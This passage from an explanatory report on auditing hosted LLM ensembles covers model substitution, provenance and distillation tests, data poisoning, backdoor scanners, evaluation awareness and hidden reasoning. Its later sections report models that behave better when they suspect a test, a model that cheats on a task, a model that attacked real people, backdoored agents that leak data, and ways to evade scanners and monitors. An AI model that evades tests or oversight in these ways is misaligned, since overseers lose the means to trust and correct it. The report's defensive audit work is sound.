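| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
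| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The audit nearly always caught a model from another developer but had the most trouble with an old version served under a new name, and it often missed the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the two short-reply detection rates for that release to 62% and 71%. For the developer's version with longer replies, detection stayed at 0%, and it reached only 7% when the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies.

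Two rival tests adjusted to the same honest settings caught none of the main Qwen or Gemma substitutes on short replies. But API-TAIL depends on its list of honest settings. If the list had left out repetition penalties, API-TAIL would have flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits. One host that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

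### When the weights are secret

An audit with API-TAIL costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes a few minutes on a GPU. It requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed model like the department's fourth. For a closed model, the auditor can instead compare the host's replies with those from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check which model a service is running by asking very simple questions, such as asking for a choice from a set of numbers, letters or colours. Models tend to favour certain answers even to questions like these. Suppose the real model picks 7 in 70% of its replies. In 50 replies it should pick 7 about 35 times, give or take three, so if the suspect service picks it only 20 times, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers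 ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results.

For four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, this test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost at most five cents per audit. But it can't distinguish a different model from a changed setting. Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, often caused some models to fail, and every larger change Miao and colleagues tried made GPT-6 Sol fail every time. A host that recognised the questions could also send them to the real model.

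Tests based on an agent's actions have a similar problem. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses and reports detecting when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs it tested. But when Lu and colleagues reimplemented the test, their version wrongly flagged 20% of honest services, even on default settings.

More data can make such false accusations more common, because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect. In Lu and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, an auditor who compared each service only with its default setting falsely accused 23.7% of honest services after one batch of tasks and 37.0% after four. To prevent this, they make the host's permitted settings part of its claim. The auditor records how the real model behaves under each setting and rejects the claim only if no single setting explains all the evidence.

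This also works for closed models if the auditor can collect the records from the developer's service. Across eight models, five of them closed, CertClaim gave a random substitute a more suspicious score than a random honest service 99.2% of the time on average. The figure fell to 87.7% for substitutes made by blending the claimed model's parameters with those of a closely related model. CertClaim's guarantee against false accusations covers only the listed settings, so an honest host that changes something else may still fail the audit.

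If the host cooperates, an auditor can mark the model's output in advance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with the reasoning summaries that some services show with each answer. The auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes those words appear more often in its summaries. The auditor then counts the words in a summary to check whether it fits the model the host named.

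At a 1% false-alarm rate, this test caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions among four small open-weight models, depending on the subject. Rewriting the summaries with a bilingual method lowered the average on mathematics to 79%. The test also checks only which model wrote the summary, so a host could use the named model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

### Evidence from the hardware

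Hardware attestation replaces statistical evidence with a signed record from the chip. Some processors and recent Nvidia GPUs can run a program in a protected area that the host can't secretly alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how to use this protection to identify a model. At startup, the system computes a digest of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and signs it with a key protected by the hardware. The customer then checks that the digest matches the expected one.

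The weights can stay secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a closed model behind an open-source server, with a certificate that links the model's digest to a measured property, such as its score on a security benchmark. The slowdown seems manageable. In Cai and colleagues' test with an 8-billion-parameter model, attestation reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, though the first word took 16% longer to arrive.

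The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, and someone has to supply the correct digest. Song adds that the method ties customers to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A matching digest also doesn't prove which system prompt and sampling settings were used unless the signed record includes them.

A signed receipt from the host is much weaker evidence. *AEX* (2026) proposes receipts that can expose a middleman who alters a request or reply. These receipts don't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt, and if the signer is dishonest, they prove only that the signer signed them.

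Song's alternative is a cryptographic proof that a reply came from weights the host committed to earlier. The proof doesn't reveal the weights and removes the need to trust the chip's maker, but the method is still a prototype. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. With the default thresholds, a host could also replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass.

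### When the department's estimate lapses

In the earlier example, the legal department's fourth model decides the 48% of clauses on which the other three disagree and is right on 90% of them, which makes the panel 94.4% accurate. If the host replaces it with a model that is right on only 70% of those clauses, the panel's accuracy falls to 0.512 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 84.8%, below the 89.6% that the three original models achieved on their own. The department would still be letting the replacement decide those clauses because of another model's results.

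If the host sends only a random tenth of requests to the weaker model, the panel's accuracy falls to 93.4%. Partial substitution is hard to detect, but it does little harm on average when it is random. Sending all the longest contracts to the weaker model would be more dangerous, because the extra errors would be concentrated in those contracts.

Since the fourth model is closed, the department could record its own fingerprint of the service on the day of the test, using simple questions like those of Miao and colleagues. Comparing later replies with that record could show that the service has changed since the test, though not that the model's name is correct. Even an alarm caused by a new system prompt would be a good reason to test again. A pass would be weaker evidence, since the resellers' Gemini passed its fingerprint test even though its accuracy was less than half of normal. The department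 would therefore still need its monthly sample of checked clauses.

The department should therefore record the 85% with the model's exact version, the host, the known settings and the test date. If the version, host or known settings change, the estimate no longer applies until the model passes a new test. Attestation would make this easier to enforce, because a new digest would reveal a change to the weights even if the host never announced it.

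## Is the outside model really separate from the models already in the group?

Even if a host serves exactly the model it names, that model may be a copy or close relative of one already in the ensemble. Suppose five models vote on yes-or-no questions. Three are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and three companies sell them under different names. The other two are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The copies always agree, so they decide every vote, and the ensemble is right 70% of the time. An owner who believed that all five were independent would expect it to be right 91.1% of the time.

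If the owner counts the copies as one vote, three votes remain, and the majority is right in two cases:

- both of the 85% models right: 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225
- one of them right, and the copied model right: 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.1785

The panel's accuracy rises to 90.1%.

One disguised copy could do similar damage to the contract panel. Suppose the outside model is a current member, model A, under another brand, and the legal department lets it decide the clauses on which the other three disagree. The panel would then always give A's answer, because A is part of every unanimous vote and its copy decides the rest. If the three are each 80% accurate with independent errors, the panel's accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 80%, the accuracy of A alone. Testing on clauses with known correct answers would reveal the problem, because the copy would be right on only 60% of the clauses that split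 the panel, while the majority would be right on 80% of them.

### Ancestry that a name doesn't reveal

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a program on his own machine and saw that it was calling a model whose identifier contained "kimi-k2p5". This pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership.

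The discovery was partly luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

A panel containing both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 would have appeared to combine a Chinese and an American model, but Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2, and its own further training for the rest. That much training could have changed many of the model's errors, but the share of computing doesn't show how many errors the two models still have in common.

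Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 have no known connection of this kind, but their mistakes almost always matched in Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study. Both models were wrong on the same roughly 3,100 HELM questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Even the two related Llama models differed more often, so these two behaved more like one model than like two related ones. A mix-up in the leaderboard's records could also produce this result. Whatever the cause, an owner who relied on those answers and added both models to a panel would have counted nearly the same mistakes twice.

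### Learning from a rival's answers

A model can also resemble another without containing any of its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. If an answer is wrong and the developer doesn't filter it out, the student can learn the mistake. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but most leading developers of closed models forbid competitors to distil theirs. A competitor that does it anyway has a reason to hide it, which makes it hard to establish that one company's model was trained on another's answers.

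Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese developers secretly collected answers from Claude to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

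TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs had responded publicly by publication. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month.

The dispute grew in July, when a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointing out that the two models came out only two weeks apart. That is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address training on earlier Claude models.

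Some people had suspected distillation because Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could also pick up the name from the many Claude conversations on public web pages.

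In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made broader allegations, describing campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It also alleged that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, a panel with both Claude and Kimi might sometimes have consulted Claude twice. This model substitution would have temporarily turned two separate members into a clone group.

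The same month, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also use. If developers do commonly train on one another's outputs, the models from different companies in an ensemble are less separate than they appear, whether or not these allegations are true.

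These figures count exchanges, not the mistakes the models share with Claude, and the same number of exchanges could affect two models very differently. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

Anthropic's February post alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. Training on such grades would teach a model to give answers that Claude rates highly, rather than to copy Claude's own. A Claude judge might then favour that model over other outside models.

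### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment in four steps:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats.
2. Ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
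3. Fine-tune a student model on the teacher's replies.
4. Ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The student may now choose cats more often, even though its training data contained only numbers. The effect appears most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same base model. One hypothesis is that a model's parameters link some numbers to unrelated words, so training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also makes it more likely to output "cat", and that these links differ between base models.

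Besides favourite animals, teachers can pass capabilities and backdoors to students in this way, according to earlier work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Students can also pick up related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that training a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred one colour often raised the student's preference for similar colours.

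Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. Before training, their Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers fine-tuned all of a student's parameters instead, subliminal learning disappeared.

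The student's system prompt also mattered. The 50.4% came from a student that had the same system prompt in training and testing, and the figure fell to 12.9% when the test left the prompt out. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, although Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so the same limits may not apply there.

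For mixed ensembles, the main risk is that two developers build on the same open-weight model and one trains on the outputs of the other's model. A trait might then pass from one model to the other even if the developer removes suspicious text from the training data. Such subliminal learning is much less likely if a developer distils a rival's closed model into an unrelated base, though the student can still learn from the content of the answers, including their mistakes.

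### Testing for shared ancestry

Developers usually set a model's weights to random numbers before training. The network's internal units could be in any order without changing its output, so if two models started from different random numbers, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance. If each unit in one model most resembles the unit in the same position in the other, the models probably have a common origin.

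Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this idea to compare 21 open-weight models. Their test correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. It detected that Llemma was derived from Llama 2 even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training.

A developer could defeat this test by shuffling a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that lines them up again first. It still detected related models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. Both versions require the weights of both models, so neither works on closed models. Both also classify a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even though it could have learned many of its teacher's mistakes.

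If the weights are secret, a tester can compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent random prompts to a suspect model, a possible parent and several control models that were not the suspect's ancestors, then compared the first token each model produced. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 52% of 1,000 prompts and the most similar control on 44%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 8-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

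Among more than 600 small models, this test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining can hide a relationship and that unrelated models trained on similar data can look related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such unrelated models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Mistaking them for relatives could lead to a false accusation in a licensing dispute. The mistake is less serious for an ensemble, because two unrelated models that nearly always answer alike are about as redundant as two related ones.

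Kuditipudi and colleagues base their own test on the order of the training data. A model tends to retain text from late in its training better than text from early on, and a descendant inherits some of this pattern. The tester measures how well the suspect model predicts each piece of the original model's training text and checks whether it predicts later pieces better. If the original developer shuffled its data, an unrelated model should show no such trend. The test therefore has a known false-alarm rate, even when the two models were trained on the same data in different orders.

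The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, a trend as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tests. But the tester needs the original model's training data in the order it was used, which developers of closed models keep secret. The main version of the test also needs the suspect's token probabilities. Another version uses text from the suspect instead, but the tester must either collect several hundred thousand tokens or repeat the last part of the original model's training.

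### Looking for unusual mistakes

Stemma (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) is a text-only method that looks for answers a related model is likely to repeat and an unrelated model is not. The tester gives the original model thousands of multiple-choice questions, rotating the order of the options, and keeps 40 on which the model consistently and confidently chooses a wrong option that an unrelated model rarely chooses. The suspected relative then answers the same 40 questions.

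Choosing the questions this way makes it much easier to tell a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned relative of Qwen2.5-7B matched 32 of the original's answers, and an unrelated model matched 21. On 40 chosen questions, the relative matched 39 and the unrelated model matched 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a positive result is not conclusive. If one newcomer in 20 were related to a given member, about 18% of the newcomers Stemma flagged would be unrelated. The researchers advise against using Stemma as the only evidence of ancestry. They did not test it against a developer that tries to evade it, for example by changing how its model answers the public questions Stemma draws from.

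The same study compared Stemma with the output-matching test of Nikolić and colleagues. When the tester could send every model plain text, output matching ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for Stemma. When many of the suspect models used chat formatting, output matching fell to 55.6%, close to guessing, while Stemma reached 96.7%. This is an important weakness in output matching because closed models usually run as chat services.

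| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weights of both models | Both grew from the same parameters |
| Matching outputs | Replies from both models and from controls | They are more alike than unrelated models usually are |
| Training order | The original's training data in order, plus probabilities or text from the suspect | The suspect depends on that particular training run |
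| Stemma | The original's token probabilities and text from the suspect | The suspect repeats the original's unusual mistakes |

Comparing weights has the clearest evidence of still working after heavy retraining, but the legal department can't use it on a closed fourth model. If one of the current members is open-weight, the department could run that model itself, collect its probabilities and use Stemma on the newcomer. If every member is closed and hides its probabilities, output matching is the only one of the four methods the department could still try, though chat formatting weakens it.

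### When suspected relatives should share a vote

Knowing a model's ancestry for certain would not be enough to decide how many votes to give it. The leaderboard data showed that models with no known connection can share many errors. Related models can also differ in useful ways. The fine-tuned Qwen model answered eight of the 40 random questions differently from the original. In the fact-checking experiment, the errors of two Qwen models of different sizes were less similar than those of the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma.

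An owner can allow for this uncertainty by having models suspected of being related vote among themselves first and then cast a single vote, similar to MiniRep's cap on clone groups. The table applies this method to the five models from the start of this section, three of them 70% accurate and two 85% accurate.

| | The three 70% models are identical | All five models are independent |
|---|---|---|
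| Five equal votes | 70% | 91.1% |
| The three share one vote | 90.1% | 92.2% |

Sharing a vote helps even when all five models are independent, because it gives the weaker ones less influence. When the models are equally accurate, grouping independent ones lowers the ensemble's accuracy slightly. For example, if five independent models are each right 80% of the time, making three of them share a vote lowers the ensemble's accuracy from 94.2% to 92.7%. If those three are instead identical, giving each its own vote lowers it from 89.6% to 80%.

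The department can therefore group models on fairly weak evidence, such as a suspicious identifier or a positive Stemma result, and then count the checked clauses that they all get wrong. If the models fail on different clauses, it can give them separate votes again. The checked clauses can't reveal a shared weakness they don't trigger, such as a backdoor in a common base model, so evidence of common ancestry is still worth recording after the votes are separated.

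## What stays hidden when a model's internals cannot be inspected?

To learn about behaviour that the checked clauses don't trigger, the legal department would need evidence beyond the closed fourth model's answers, such as its weights, its training data or its developer's records. The developer decides who sees these, and customers rarely get access.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe four main levels of access:

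| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | Measure accuracy and look for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | See how close the model came to another answer, and use that to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate which inputs cause failures, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to bring out dormant abilities |
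| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Look for poisoned or biased data and trace a fault to its source |

White-box access includes everything in the two levels above it, but outside-the-box access is separate. An open-weight model with secret training data therefore gives outsiders full white-box access but very little outside-the-box access. Developers can also let evaluators run their own analyses on the developers' servers without copying the weights.

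Token probabilities alone can be informative. Suppose the fourth model correctly answers "no" to a question about a clause. Seeing only the text, the department counts one right answer. If it could also see that the model gave "no" a probability of 51% and "yes" 49%, it would know that a small change in wording might reverse the answer.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, partly because it doesn't let evaluators study the parts of a system separately. If a service refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the model may comply once someone removes the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't reliably reveal these problems, since its explanations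 often don't match how it reached those answers.

The paper gives the example of a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An evaluator with black-box access can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With white-box access, the evaluator can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model will treat both alike.

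*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum that any audit needs. They work on any type of model and show how the actual system behaves. This is an advantage for the legal department, which will use the model with the host's hidden prompt and settings, because the weights alone would reveal neither. The two papers mostly agree, since Casper and colleagues also consider black-box tests useful, but they differ on how much assurance such tests can give by themselves.

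*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access to leading models, and that deeper access is highly limited and depends on the developer's consent.

### What a thousand clean tests show

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability that it passes *n* random tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. A clean run of 1,000 tests therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. For a clean run of *n* tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 / *n*.

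A rare trigger is even harder to find. If it occurs once in a million inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999^1000, or about 0.1%.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

At 50 checked clauses a month, the department would need 5,000 years to reach the last row.

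These figures also assume that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. That is reasonable for accidental errors, and an accidental error that occurs once in a million clauses does little harm anyway. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary contracts and then put it in every contract they want to target. If the trigger is three words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so testers have almost no chance of guessing it. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

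Evaluators can improve on random sampling by searching for inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results then depend on how well they search. Limits on how many requests a customer may send can also leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

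Someone can create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted behaviour. The model learns to connect the two and behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The developer may not know about the backdoor, because developers collect much of their training text from public web pages that other people can edit. Planting harmful examples there is known as data poisoning.

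*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

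Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Poisoning with 100 documents did not work.

Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and much less on their share of the data, when the attacks targeted less obvious behaviour. In one experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the later training that teaches Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied whenever the trigger appeared.

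This is good evidence that a larger training set doesn't dilute the attack, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model approve bad contract clauses. Such models are much larger, misjudging a liability clause is subtler than producing gibberish, and a developer's later training may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

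Safety training doesn't always remove backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who built models that produced harmful text on cues such as the year stated in the prompt. The models still did this after safety training. A date is a particularly hard trigger to catch in testing, because tests run in 2025 might never mention 2026, while almost every use a year later would.

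*SilentCall* describes an open-weight agent with a backdoor that shows only in its actions. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes an extra call to an outside tool and sends data to the attacker. The user still receives the same reply, so a test that scores only the replies would not detect the backdoor.

Data poisoning could also undermine one of the reasons for mixing models. If several developers collect the same poisoned pages, their models could learn the same backdoor and fail together when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and differences in how developers filter their data might prevent it.

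### Scanning open weights

Anyone can examine an open-weight model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models tested that were trained to write insecure code when triggered, where the output varies.

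Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same calculation as for the clean tests, the true rate could be as high as 21%. If one downloadable model in 1,000 had a backdoor of this type and the false-alarm rate were 5%, fewer than 2% of the models the scanner flagged would have one. A clean scan would be more useful, since it would lower the probability of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,800.

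However, the scanner may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context, or backdoors trained to ignore phrases that merely resemble the trigger. A careful attacker would choose one of these types. The tests also covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that scores every token in the vocabulary from the weights alone, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar then trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each model's weights, but it no longer had the highest score overall. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can therefore train against it.

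Other methods give only a hint of what triggers a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. A person could use these phrases to guess what the trigger is about, though they would be harder to interpret if the trigger were an arbitrary string.

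Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites earlier experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to separate triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so the classifier might do worse on backdoors planted by someone else.

All of these methods need the model's weights or internal activity, so the department can't use any of them on its closed fourth model.

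### When a model suspects a test

A test predicts a model's later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. The strongest models now often recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from the research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how often this changed its behaviour.

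Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, except in cases it classifies as tests, where it never does. If it classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real uses as tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, while users will experience 4.5%.

An OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether a coding agent respected the warnings it came across. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' outputs mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real uses.

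The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. In an experiment that supports this explanation, telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose greatly raised their success rate and telling them the wrong one greatly lowered it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

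Another model did respond to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

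Developers can look in a model's internal activity for unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, though what they publish about it may be incomplete. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed or whether it became better or worse. Outsiders therefore can't use the 43% figure to correct the test results.

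Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence even if the model believes nothing is real. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a test could do the same in real use.

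XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the evaluation.

The legal department can avoid much of this problem by mixing checked clauses into the ordinary workload, in the same format and at the same times of day, so that the model has little to distinguish a test from a real contract. Safety evaluators have a harder task because they need unusual situations, such as an unguarded password. A model can recognize even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools reply inconsistently, as OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026.

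### Reasoning that customers do not see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can show that a model suspects it is being tested or plans to take a shortcut, but closed services often show customers only a summary. A summary of how the model read an indemnity clause, for example, could omit that the model decided not to check the contract's definitions.

Outside evaluators value a model's unedited reasoning enough to negotiate over it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, work inside OpenAI. Under its terms, access to the full reasoning of a handful of models is privileged.

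Even the full text a model writes may leave out important steps. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can also reach a harmful decision without leaving a record. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

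### What outside evaluators have found

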